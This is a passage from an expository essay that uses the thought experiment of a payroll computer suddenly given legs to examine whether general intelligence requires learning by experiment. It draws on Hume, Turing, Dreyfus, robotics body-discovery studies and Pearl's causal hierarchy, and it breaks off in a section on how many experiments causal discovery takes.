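# Does general intelligence require learning by experiment? The case of a computer that suddenly acquires legs

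## The computer that acquires legs, and where the idea comes from

A provisional definition of general intelligence is the capacity to reach goals across many different domains, including new ones, though philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) still dispute the definition. A domain, such as chess or walking, is a class of tasks that share structure, so that skill at some of them helps with the rest. A program that plays chess well and can do nothing else has domain-specific intelligence, which is competence limited to a class of tasks that its makers fixed in advance.

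People have long asked whether a system can be generally intelligent without being able to learn by experiment. Experimenting means acting partly to find out what the action does, and observing the result. Learning means a lasting change in what a system can do, caused by its experience. For example, a house guest does both by pressing unlabelled switches until the porch light comes on and remembering the right switch the next evening.

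In this thought experiment, a computer suddenly acquires legs. Nobody foresaw this, so nobody wrote a program for walking, and the computer can use the legs only by trying them and learning from what happens. The argument's conclusion is that general intelligence, unlike skill in a fixed domain, requires the ability to learn by experiment.

### The case in detail

Suppose the computer has only ever done payroll calculations. It now has two legs, each with a motor at the hip, knee and ankle. A number sent to a motor turns the joint one way or the other. Each joint returns its angle, and a sensor in the casing registers tilt, so the computer can sense some of its own movement. It runs on a battery charged by a light panel, and its instructions already include keeping the battery charged. Legs could serve that goal, because the computer stands in a dim corner four metres from a bright window.

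The computer has no program for walking and no data about which motor drives which joint, whether a positive number bends the knee or straightens it, how heavy the limbs are, or even that limbs can carry a body across a floor. The situation is unforeseen in the sense that neither the computer's makers nor its past experience prepared it for having legs. Whoever built the legs may well have understood them perfectly, but that knowledge is not in the computer.

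An ordinary payroll program does nothing with the legs. Its instructions refer to hours, wages and tax codes, and none of them reads the joint angles or sends a number to the motors. If a stray current made the knee jerk, the angle reading would change, but the program would carry on as before. It would not use the legs even if the battery were running down.

A system that can experiment sends a small positive number to the first motor for half a second and compares the readings before and after. One angle has dropped from 90 degrees to 84, and the other five have hardly moved. When it sends a negative number, the same angle rises. It stores the result and goes on to the second motor. Twelve trials, one in each direction for each motor, give it a rough table of which command moves which joint. With the table, it can try moving joints in combination. Some combinations tilt the casing, some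 tip it over, and some shift it two centimetres towards the window, so that the charging current rises slightly. The system keeps the combinations that raise the current, varies them, and keeps the variations that work better.

The system gains by building on earlier results. If each of the six motors can push forward, push backward or stay off, there are 3^6 = 729 possible commands at each moment, and 729^10, or about 4 × 10^28, possible sequences for a movement lasting ten moments. No machine could try that many at random, but the table from the first twelve trials lets the system skip most of them. USC Viterbi's *A Robotic Leg, Born Without Prior Knowledge, Learns to Walk* (2019) reports that roboticists have built a real leg that starts in much the same way, making random movements and using them to form an internal map of the limb.

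The case tacitly assumes that the computer can send signals to the motors, that the machine survives its falls, and that the same command has roughly the same effect from one hour to the next. Without that last assumption, the table would be worthless by the time it was complete. The case also assumes that the experimenting system contains a program for trying things, comparing readings and storing what worked. It excludes a program for *walking*, but leaves open how much general machinery for learning the computer had before the legs arrived, and where that machinery came from.

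### Environment, policy, prior and weights

Researchers who study learning machines use the word "environment" for whatever receives a system's actions and returns observations. For the computer in the corner, the environment includes the floor, the light and the window. It also includes the legs, since the computer sends them commands and gets readings back. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, described learning to Petillo as interacting with an unknown environment and building a model of it from the data. She compared this to the way scientists do experiments, gather data and then form theories.

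A policy is a rule that assigns an action to any history of actions and observations. If a₁ is the first action and o₁ the observation that follows, the history after t steps is h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), and the policy π gives the next action as π(h). The payroll program also has a policy, whose outputs depend on the hours and wages in the history but not on the joint angles.

A system can learn while following a fixed policy, because its behavior also depends on its history. For example, a machine might follow the policy "try any motor that has no result on record; otherwise repeat the movement that has raised the charging current most." Its record of results grows, so it moves better on the second day than on the first.

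A prior is what a system assumes, and how strongly, before it has evidence from the situation at hand. Say the computer gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the first motor, that a positive number bends the knee and that it straightens it. Say also that the angle sensor reports the direction correctly nine times in ten. After one trial in which the reading indicates bending, Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence) gives

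P(bends) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and a second trial with the same result raises the figure to about 0.99. With a prior of zero on the hypothesis that the wires move anything, no number of trials would help, because zero times any evidence is still zero. A system can also have a prior about hypotheses in general. The best-known one formalises Occam's razor, which Kosoy explained to Petillo as the idea that simple hypotheses deserve more weight at the outset than complicated ones.

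The last distinction concerns neural networks, on which most current AI systems rest. A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure called gradient descent measures how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss, L) and moves every weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Petillo offers the picture of a ball that rolls down a hilly landscape towards sea level, with the risk that it comes to rest in some hollow on the way. After training, engineers commonly fix the weights and put the network to use. It still turns inputs into outputs, but the stored numbers stay as they were.

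If the legs arrive at that point, the network may accept the joint readings as input and produce a command, but its weights will not change, however the leg moves. It can still adapt through in-context learning, which means adapting to new information within one session without changing its weights. Otherwise somebody has to retrain it. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has said that when a machine meets the unexpected, people must take it offline, reprogram it and retrain it, which is no use in the middle of a task. In 2017 the agency began to fund about 30 research groups to build systems that keep learning while they work, without losing what they learned before. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) argues that a system that learned from raw experience would bypass the engineers' whole pipeline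 and could operate in changing or poorly understood environments.

### Earlier forms of the thought

The contrast between a mechanism for each task and one capacity for all of them goes back at least to René Descartes. In the fifth part of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others. Reason, he wrote, is "a universal instrument which can be used in all sorts of situations," whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each action. He thought no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life. If programs are substituted for organs, his machine resembles the payroll computer, which has a program for calculating wages but none for controlling legs. In this passage, however, Descartes discusses reason but does not mention experiment.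 He took the argument to show that people have an immaterial soul.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes the passage in *What Computers Can't Do* and gives two replies. The first is that Descartes was thinking of machines with relatively few possible states. A digital computer has so many that it could, in principle, respond to a seemingly indefinite number of situations, in which case the argument for a soul fails. The second reply is nearly the opposite of Descartes's view. A computer, or a brain in a bottle, might still be unable to deal with new sorts of situations, because being in a situation at all may depend on practical activity, which requires a body that moves. Legs might therefore be part of what makes it possible for a machine to respond to surprises, rather than just another surprise for it to handle. Dreyfus did not think adding legs would be enough, either. He denied that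 a computer running the heuristic programs of his day could reproduce the human body's role, even if it had wheels and manipulators.

His target was a view of intelligence in which the body plays little part. The physical symbol system hypothesis, which the paper *Turing* (2014) attributes to the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, locates the root of intelligent action in symbols. On such a view, the intelligence of the computer in the corner would lie in what it does with its stored expressions, and the legs would be only equipment. Dreyfus quotes Simon as predicting that engineers would automate a flexible central nervous system long before a comparably flexible system for sensing, handling things or moving about. Dreyfus asked in reply whether the work of the central nervous system might depend on the locomotive system.

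Alan Turing, the mathematician who devised the theoretical model of the programmable computer, brought experiment into the discussion. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said in 1947, and in 1950 he proposed that programmers imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educate it. Proudfoot's *Child machines* traces this idea through his writings. The machine would start with very little built-in capacity and acquire the rest under a teacher. Turing hoped for a snowball effect, in which each thing the machine learned would make the next easier to learn.

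Turing also designed a learning mechanism, the P-type machine, which starts with an incomplete program and runs on tentative lines of code. A "pain" signal cancels the tentative lines, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent, so wrong behaviour gradually becomes rare. The computer with legs could use the same procedure if a fall counted as pain and a rise in the charging current as pleasure. Turing tried to train a P-type by hand, with pencil and paper, but found the result disappointing because the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

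In 1948 Turing described a robot with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain. He said it should "roam the countryside" to have a chance of finding things out for itself, though he warned that this would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical. He turned instead to a "brain" with no hands or feet that could work on chess and code-breaking. He expected it to have trouble with languages, because learning them seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and the ability to move around.

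The computer with legs has no teacher, unlike the usual child machine. Proudfoot recounts that in 1951 Christopher Strachey, who wrote an early draughts program, wanted a machine to learn first with a teacher's help, as a child does, but considered learning from experience without a teacher one of the most important features of thinking. That same year, Anthony Oettinger ran a small program at Cambridge that learned from experience in roughly this way. It simulated a child sent shopping, learned which simulated shop stocked which goods, and afterwards went straight to the right shop.

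Later writers made coping with the unforeseen part of the idea of general intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* collects definitions by psychologists, many of which stress learning and adaptation, and infers from this emphasis that the environment may hold surprises nobody could have anticipated. An intelligent agent may therefore do worse than a specialist in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn. In The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss includes exploration and experimentation in the learning that general intelligence needs. Exploration here means choosing an action for what it may teach, while accepting worse immediate results. According to *General intelligence*, an artificial general intelligence could learn domains it knew nothing about when it was switched on.

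The closest parallel to the case of the legs is *General intelligence test*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that defines a general intelligence as one that does not perform stupidly in a novel environment. The post recommends testing a machine outside its domain of competence and keeping the choice of test secret, because a programmer who has the questions in advance can prepare for them. In the comments, one participant imagined an AI optimised for language that gained control of mechanical manipulators. He thought that if it could use them well enough to catch a ball, that would be huge evidence of general intelligence. Another objected that catching balls is a narrow skill, and that engineers could add a ready-made module for it to any language program. The reply was that the origin of the skill matters so much for this reason, and that observers can be sure of general intelligence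 only if the AI developed the skill without such a module. The case of the legs includes the same condition, since nobody wrote the program for walking. The objector answered that developing the skill this way is sufficient but not necessary, because a general intelligence might also take over narrow modules that already existed.

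## The argument, premise by premise

The story of the computer with legs is about one machine, but its conclusion covers every generally intelligent system. Four premises connect the two:

1. A generally intelligent system acts intelligently in situations that nobody foresaw.
2. In some of these situations, the right act depends on facts that the system neither has nor can derive.
3. The system can get those facts only by trying things and observing what happens.
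4. To profit from its trials, the system must retain and use the results, which is learning.

Therefore, a generally intelligent system must be able to learn by experiment.

### All unforeseen situations, or only many

Premise 1 does not specify how many unforeseen situations a generally intelligent system must handle. If the system must handle all of them, a single situation that requires experiment is enough to prove the conclusion, even if no other situation does. A system that cannot learn by experiment would fail in that situation, so it would not be generally intelligent.

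In symbols, let G(x) mean that system x is generally intelligent, A(x, s) that x acts intelligently in situation s, and E(x) that x can learn by experiment. The argument then has this form:

- For every x, if G(x), then A(x, s) for every unforeseen situation s.
- There is an unforeseen situation s\* such that, for every x, if A(x, s\*), then E(x).
- So for every x, if G(x), then E(x).

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together are meant to establish the middle line, and the reasoning is valid.

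But no human being can handle every unforeseen situation. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, credits human versatility for people reaching the deep ocean and learning to fly, which their ancestors did not do. It concludes that human intelligence is still not universal, because people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. In ordinary usage, general intelligence also doesn't require handling "all" situations. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, writers often describe artificial general intelligence as flexible across a wide range of domains, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that exceed people in practically all of them.

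With "many" instead of "all" in premise 1, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises. Suppose there were 100 unforeseen situations and a generally intelligent system had to handle at least 60. If 30 of them required experiment, a system that couldn't experiment could still handle the other 70 and qualify. If 50 required it, that system could handle at most 50, which is too few. For n situations, m of which require experiment, and a threshold of k, the conclusion follows only if n − m < k. But "some" in premise 2 guarantees only that m is at least 1. A defender of the argument would therefore have to show that situations requiring experiment are common, and nobody has a list of unforeseen situations to count.

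The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that a system able to learn by experiment is more general than an otherwise identical one that isn't. As long as it experiments only when it needs to, it can handle everything the other can, plus the situations that require experiments. But the other system might still be general enough to count as generally intelligent.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) give some support to premise 1. They call robustness to a qualitatively unknown future an important facet of general intelligence, and relate it to Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that can't be quantified. They argue that the main formalisms of machine learning leave this out, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) often fail in unforeseen situations. This is a reason to expect a generally intelligent system to cope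 with surprises, though it doesn't establish how many. Some definitions make the argument unnecessary. Voss's essay in The Kurzweil Library defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything in principle, including by experiment, which already implies the conclusion.

Premise 1 also depends on what counts as acting intelligently. A computer whose new legs dangle over a stairwell might do best to keep them still. But if acting intelligently meant only choosing the most cautious act given what the system already knows, a machine that never tried anything might satisfy premise 1 everywhere. The argument therefore requires that the system usually reach its goal when it has a reasonably safe way to do so. In the dim corner, the floor is clear and the battery is running down, so a machine that never moves its legs will lose power.

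### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for premise 2 in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He imagined a person with the strongest powers of reason who is "brought on a sudden into this world". This person would see one event follow another but could not, without more experience, infer any matter of fact beyond what was present to memory and the senses. Hume reasoned that the opposite of a matter of fact never implies a contradiction. People can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt, so logic alone cannot rule it out.

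The same is true of the motors. "A positive number bends the left knee" and "a positive number straightens the left knee" are both consistent, and a perfect logician with no other information could not choose between them. Mathematics helps once some facts are known. In Hume's example, geometry helps people apply a law of motion to the parts of a machine, but they discovered the law through experience.

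However, Hume's newcomer has no past experience, whereas a computer may have a great deal of stored information. A computer with a robotics textbook could infer that legs probably come in mirrored pairs and that knees bend only one way. Premise 2 therefore needs a situation in which the computer can't derive the answer from what it has stored. For example, the textbook would not record which wire somebody soldered to which motor last night.

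Hume's argument also does not establish premise 3. He wrote that peasants, infants and even animals learn the qualities of objects "by observing the effects", and gave the example of a child who touches a candle flame and then avoids candles. The child caused the burn, but Hume required only that learners have experience, not that they produce it by acting. His argument does not settle whether watching would be enough.

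### Twelve unlabelled motors

A larger pair of legs shows how much a machine might have to find out, and how quickly trials can supply it. Suppose there are twelve motors, six to a leg, and an angle sensor on every joint. The computer knows which sensor belongs to which joint, and that each motor drives exactly one joint. It does not know which motor drives which joint, or whether a positive number bends that joint or straightens it. There are 12! ways to pair the motors with the joints and 2^12 combinations of directions, so the number of possible wirings is

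12! × 2^12 = 479,001,600 × 4,096 ≈ 1.96 × 10^12.

The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 40.8, so the computer lacks about 40.8 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Guessing can't realistically replace information here, because a blind guess has about one chance in two trillion of being completely right. There are twelve motors with 24 possibilities each, so a blind guess gets only 0.5 of them right on average.

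Twelve trials are enough for the computer to work out the wiring. It sends a positive number to one motor at a time and records which joint moves and in which direction. The first trial has 24 possible results, the second has 22 because one joint is already taken, and the last has 2. Multiplying 24 × 22 × … × 2 gives exactly 12! × 2^12, the number of possible wirings, so the twelve results determine the wiring completely.

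With good sensors, the computer can work out which motor moves which joint, and in which direction, from one trial. It sends 1 unit to motor 1, 2 units to motor 2, and so on up to 12, all at once. If every joint turns by one degree per unit, a joint that straightens by 7 degrees must belong to motor 7, and a positive number must straighten it. This works only if the computer senses every joint and each joint responds in the same known proportion, without noise. If the sensors report only bending, straightening or no movement, the computer needs three trials, in which it gives each motor its own sequence of forward, backward and off. Leaving out the sequence that is always off, the 26 possible sequences form 13 pairs of opposites. Each motor needs a sequence from a different pair, because a motor with reversed wiring produces the opposite sequence at its joint, and 13 pairs are enough for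 twelve motors.

Poorer feedback has the reverse effect. Turing (1950) pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number given. If the computer received only "pass" or "fail" after each trial, it would gain at most one bit per trial, and no method could guarantee finding the correct wiring in fewer than 41 trials.

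Noise also raises the number of trials needed. Suppose a command turns a joint by 6 degrees, and the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 6 degrees. A single reading then gives the wrong direction about 16 percent of the time. Even if the computer knew which joint each motor drove, its chance of getting all twelve directions right from one reading each would be about one in eight. Averaging nine readings for each motor cuts the standard deviation to 2 degrees and raises that chance to about 98 percent, but takes 108 trials.

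*Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version of this problem in simulation. The agent shares a scene with many objects, only some of which its signals control, and it must find out which ones belong to its body and what each signal does. It sends signals in random order, with some moments when it sends none. For each object, it compares the average change when it sends a given signal with the average change when it sends nothing, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a steady wind, for instance, for its own. It then shuffles the labels of the trials many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

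With a strict statistical threshold, the method found 99.7 percent of the objects under the agent's control when all the objects were lights. In scenes that mixed robotic dogs, drones and lights, it found only about 56 percent, and about 41 percent of the objects it picked out did not belong to the agent. More trials improved the results in the mixed scenes, although gains slowed after about 310. Failed commands, sensor errors and disturbances from the environment all made the agent miss more of its body. The figure of twelve trials therefore applies to an unusually simple and reliable machine.

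The computer with twelve motors also starts with a lot of knowledge about its own sensors. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) studied an agent that lacked most of this knowledge. It controlled a simulated robot that moved on two treads, like a tank. The agent received 29 numbers from the sensors and could send two numbers to the motors, but it had no information about what any of them meant. One of the 24 distance sensors was broken and always returned the same value.

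The agent wandered for 20 minutes, running 1,200 one-second trials of commands chosen at random from a set of 32. It had already worked out how its sensors were arranged from the statistics of their readings, so it could represent each command's effect as a pattern of apparent motion across them. It averaged these patterns over many places because the same movement changes the readings differently near a wall than in the open. It then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the patterns that accounted for most of the variation. The strongest was a pure rotation, which the agent could produce by running its treads in opposite directions, and the next was straight movement, with both treads running the same way. From then on it could use one control for turning and another for advancing.

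This is close to the case of the legs, and the agent learned what its motors did by trying them. But Pierce and Kuipers had given it methods from statistics and control theory. They also assumed that sensor readings change roughly linearly with motor commands, and that nothing in the room moves unless the robot does. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* (2001), Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues wrote that the earlier work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem.

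### A wiring diagram of six bytes

The calculation exposes a weakness in premise 3, the claim that the system can get the missing facts *only* by trying things. The computer lacks 40.8 bits, so six bytes are enough to specify the entire wiring. If somebody sends the computer those six bytes in a code it knows, it can skip all the trials.

A system might also get the missing facts from a manual, or reason its way to them if it has enough background knowledge. *The role and nature of learning for an artifact* points out that animals are born knowing how to swim and walk. Pierce and Kuipers acknowledged that their problem was an idealisation, because engineers normally build such knowledge into a robot and evolution builds it into an animal. Turing expected a teacher to need far fewer rewards and punishments once the machine could take instructions in a language.

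Sun and colleagues accidentally found an alternative to experiment, which is to ask for the mapping from signals to body parts. When they described the body-discovery problem to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, it typically either asked for that mapping or replied with a disclaimer about its architecture. They took this as a sign of fundamental limitations in language models. But asking is sensible if someone might know the mapping, and the model had only a written description of the problem and no motors to try. The result is therefore poor evidence about what a current model would do if it could send signals and read the sensors.

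A defender can repair premise 3 by limiting it to situations in which the system has no other source of information, such as a diagram, a teacher, a useful instinct or a relevant precedent. How much this weakens the argument depends on premise 1. If a generally intelligent system must handle *all* unforeseen situations, the repair barely weakens it, because one situation with no other source is enough to support the conclusion. If the system must handle only many of them, which is the more plausible version of premise 1, every manual and helpful instinct reduces the number of situations that require experiment, and those left may be too few to support the conclusion.

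### From moving the legs to walking

The six bytes would let the computer bend a chosen knee, but they would not be enough for it to walk. Even with perfect knowledge of its wiring, it could still fall over when it stood up.

A little mechanics shows what is missing. Treat the machine as a weight at height h above its ankles. For small tilts, the angle θ grows according to

d²θ/dt² = (g/h) θ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at half a metre, a machine that starts at rest with a tilt of one degree reaches ten degrees in about 0.7 seconds. To stay up, it has to push back in time and with roughly the right force, and the wiring diagram contains neither the timing nor the force. A system that already knew mechanics could derive the equation and might only have to measure h. One that did not would have to find a correction that worked, probably after many falls.

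Roboticists often treat learning to control a limb and learning to walk with it as separate problems. In *Brain-Body-Task Co-Adaptation can Improve Autonomous Learning and Speed of Bipedal Walking* (2024), a robot first "babbles" by sending random commands to three motors and recording how the limb moves. A neural network learns from this record which commands produce a desired movement. The network can then make the limb follow a path, but someone or something still has to find a path that results in walking. Johnson (2003), in *Emerging Technology*, described an animated figure at the stage after babbling. It could already move its legs and mostly had to learn to stay upright. On its first attempt it collapsed and flailed its legs. Later it took about six strides before falling on its side, and after many more attempts it walked across the screen.

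A wiring diagram therefore replaces only some of the experiments. With it, the computer can skip the twelve trials that identify the motors, but it will still fall while learning to walk. A longer file could contain a full walking program for that exact body, but somebody else would have had to work the program out.

### What the system has to keep

According to premise 4, a system must retain and use the results of a trial to benefit from it, but there are exceptions. A machine might twitch at random, topple against the window and recharge its battery without needing to remember how it got there. A simple controller might push back against each tilt as the sensor detects it, using each observation once and keeping none. Both get some benefit from acting and observing without learning.

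The premise holds when a result has to guide later actions. If the computer forgot each reading before the next trial, it would know no more about its wiring after twelve trials than at the start. It needs the whole table of readings at once to walk to the window.

It is less clear how long the computer must keep the table. The premises show only that the table must last as long as the task does. A neural network with fixed weights could hold all twelve readings in its working context, cross the room, and lose them when the session ended. It would have completed the task through in-context learning, but it would have to start again the next day. Whether the readings lasted long enough for this to count as learning is partly a matter of definition.

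The procedure for testing motors can stay fixed, since only the table has to change. Turing compared such permanent rules to the Constitution of the United States, and thought that learning changes only more modest rules that hold temporarily.

### Having the ability and using it

The conclusion is about what a system can do, and a system can have an ability without using it. A computer whose legs came with a diagram and a walking program would have no reason to test the motors one by one. A generally intelligent system that never experimented would not be a counterexample, as long as it could experiment when it had to. Watching such a system in familiar surroundings would therefore not reveal whether it had the ability.

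An ability is also different from an opportunity. A pianist staying in a house without a piano still knows how to play. Likewise, a computer with its outputs disconnected cannot try anything at that moment, but it may still have the machinery to run trials and learn from them. If "able" meant "able here and now", anyone could remove a machine's general intelligence by unplugging its motors.

Even if the ability to learn by experiment is necessary for general intelligence, it is not sufficient. Pierce and Kuipers's agent learned by experiment to control its treads, and Oettinger's program of 1951 learned which shops stocked which goods, but neither could do much else. A computer that taught itself to walk would not have shown that it could also learn a language or run a business. The four premises therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from that of the forum participant who thought a self-taught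 skill was sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

None of the premises involves a body. The legs matter because they arrive without warning and have unknown effects, and the same can be true of new software commands. Suppose the payroll computer gains access to twelve undocumented database commands. It could run each one on a dummy record and see which fields changed. This would be an experiment in the same sense as moving a knee.

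Turing expected to educate a machine that had no legs. He wrote that it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, but added, "We need not be too concerned about the legs, eyes, etc." He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

Ma and Narayanan defend a similar position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (January 2026). They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by tying them to things outside the symbols. They collect five established definitions of intelligence and argue that an agent would satisfy all five if it had four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience.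 They then argue that an agent without a body could have all four.

They argue that prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics alone. Motivation does need grounding, because a system must be able to rank states of its environment as better or worse. Understanding causes requires interaction, because the agent must find out which of its actions change its environment, but that environment can be digital. To show that learning from experience does not require a body, they point to programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error.

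The main illustration is a language model that runs on a server, stores its memories in files and writes its own tools. A person sets it the goal of earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent could sell code fixes, data processing or small programs, compare the average return from each, and then expand what pays or look for something new. This would be learning by experiment, with income replacing the charging current. However, the agent is a thought experiment, and it relies on the person to transfer money and get past websites that block bots. It therefore has some use of a human body, even though it has none of its own.

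Their claim that a body is unnecessary has better support than their claim that grounding is necessary. They can establish the first by showing that the four properties suffice for intelligence and that a bodiless agent could have them. They would also need to rule out every way of being intelligent without the properties that depend on grounding to establish the second. They reply that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but this does not exclude some ungrounded ability missing from their list. They acknowledge that different definitions could lead to different conclusions. Because their list already includes learning from experience, their paper is not independent evidence that general intelligence requires learning.

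They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, although they think a system could in principle learn it from images and sound with enough data and computing power. On their view, a system could be intelligent without any feel for balance, but might still need real legs and a real floor to acquire it.

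## What acting reveals that watching does not, and what it costs

Hume's child learned about the flame by touching it, but a child who watched a moth fly into it might have learned much the same thing. Premise 3 holds only if there are facts that a system can learn by acting but not by watching.

Suppose the computer leaves its new motors alone for a month and only logs when stray current flows through the left hip motor (A) and when its casing sways (B). In the log, P(A) = 0.5, P(B given A) = 0.8 and P(B given not A) = 0.2. The computer needs to know whether the casing would sway if the computer sent the current itself.

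The current may drive the motor, which rocks the casing. Or a draught may rock the casing and turn the hip joint, which turns the motor and generates current, as in a bicycle dynamo. Under either explanation, current and swaying occur together 40 percent of the time, each occurs alone 10 percent of the time, and neither occurs in the remaining 40 percent. Every entry in the log is therefore equally probable under both explanations, so by Bayes's rule the log does not change the odds between them, however long it is.

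The computer can distinguish the two hypotheses by intervening, which means setting a variable itself instead of watching it take a value. If current causes swaying, the casing sways with probability 0.8 when the computer switches the current on. If swaying causes current, switching the current on has no effect, and the casing sways with its usual probability of 0.5. Suppose the computer switches the current on at ten randomly chosen moments and records eight sways. Each sway multiplies the odds in favour of "current causes swaying" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Together, the ten trials multiply the odds by 1.6^8 × 0.4^2, or about 6.9. Twenty trials with sixteen sways would multiply them by about 47.

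Passing lorries could also produce the log. Suppose the floor vibrates half the time, and the current and the swaying are each about 89 percent likely while it vibrates and 11 percent likely while it doesn't. If neither affects the other, the figures in the log come out the same again. Separating all three explanations takes two interventions:

| Explanation | Chance of swaying when the computer switches the current on | Chance of current when somebody rocks the casing |
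|---|---|---|
| Current causes swaying | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Swaying causes current | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Vibration causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A good clock would help a little. If the current always started before the swaying, the computer could rule out that the swaying causes the current, but not that a vibration causes both and reaches the motor first.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem arises with other numbers too. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a situation with a structural causal model. The model consists of observed variables, unobserved background factors, probabilities for those factors, and a rule that sets each observed variable based on some of the others and the background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant and leaving the other rules unchanged.

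Each model answers questions at three levels, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level, seeing, covers how likely swaying is given that current is flowing. The middle level, doing, covers how likely swaying is if the computer switches the current on, written P(B | do(A)). The highest level, imagining, covers whether the casing would have swayed without the current, given that the current flowed and the casing swayed. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats watching as the special case of an intervention on nothing, so the answers about doing include the answers about seeing, but not vice versa.

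In one of their examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. Yet 25 percent of patients would survive if everybody got the drug, and 40 percent would survive if nobody did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors gave it to the patients it could help. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90 percent would have died if they had taken the drug. That last figure belongs to the highest level, and no experiment can measure it directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

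According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the levels almost never coincide. If somebody drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that a lower level settled every question at a higher level would be zero. For seeing and doing, a stronger result holds without exception. Whatever the true model is, another model matches it in everything an observer could see but differs in the effect of at least one intervention.

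The proof has two cases. If some variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues build a rival model in which a single hidden factor drives all of them and none affects any other, as the lorries do in the table. If no variable depends on another, they add a dependence that doesn't change the observations. For example, treatment and recovery may be statistically independent, with each of the four combinations occurring a quarter of the time. Treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at 1/2 in one model that fits these data, but raises it to 3/4 in another, where the people who would benefit normally go untreated. So a motor may have an effect even if it seems to have none in the log.

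The theorem assumes essentially only that the rules have an order in which they can run. Because it puts no other limit on what the true model might be, it gives premise 3 less support than it may appear to. It concerns a system that knows nothing about causes beyond the observations. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that observation can never support causal conclusions, and devote much of their chapter to cases in which it can, given some assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise write that studying interventions needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations. The theorem therefore supports only a weaker form of premise 3, that a system needs either an intervention or some prior knowledge of causes. The intervention need not be the system's own. If a technician switched the current at random and the computer knew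 it, the technician's data would be just as good.

### When watching is enough

Suppose the computer has a vibration sensor and knows that nothing except vibration affects both the current and the swaying, and that swaying does not drive the current. It can then compute the result of an intervention it never performs. It looks up how often the casing sways with the current on, separately for times with vibration (V) and without, and weights the two figures by how common those times are:

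P(B | do(A)) = P(B | A, V) × P(V) + P(B | A, not V) × P(not V) = 0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The answer matches the bottom row of the table. A short note titled *3 layer causal hierarchy* lists two ways to get such a probability: a randomised trial, or a calculation from a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of what causes what, with probabilities attached. The computer in the corner was given no such diagram of its legs, so it would have to get one before it could do the calculation.

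Observation alone can sometimes reveal part of the causal structure. Suppose the hip current and the knee current switch on and off independently, each on half the time, and the casing tilts exactly when at least one of them is on. The currents are unrelated over the whole log, but they are related among the moments when the casing is tilted, because if one is off, the other must be on. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, call a variable like the tilt an unshielded collider. Only a common effect leaves this pattern, provided there are no hidden common causes and no feedback, and independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than a numerical coincidence. Under those conditions, the computer could conclude that the currents cause the tilt without changing either current.

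A chain gives no such clue. Suppose a current affects a joint and the joint affects the tilt, and each link transmits the wrong signal 10 percent of the time. An example in Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the reversed chain, from tilt to joint to current, can produce identical observations. In both chains, current and tilt are independent once the joint's position is known. But if the current were deliberately switched on, a tilt would occur with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reversed one. Whether a patient observer can do without experiments therefore depends on how the parts are connected, which the observer does not know in advance.

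### How many experiments a causal structure takes

Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments are enough to find every direct causal link among N variables. They define an experiment as a whole study, with as many trials as the statistics require, in which the experimenter randomises some or none of the variables and watches the rest.
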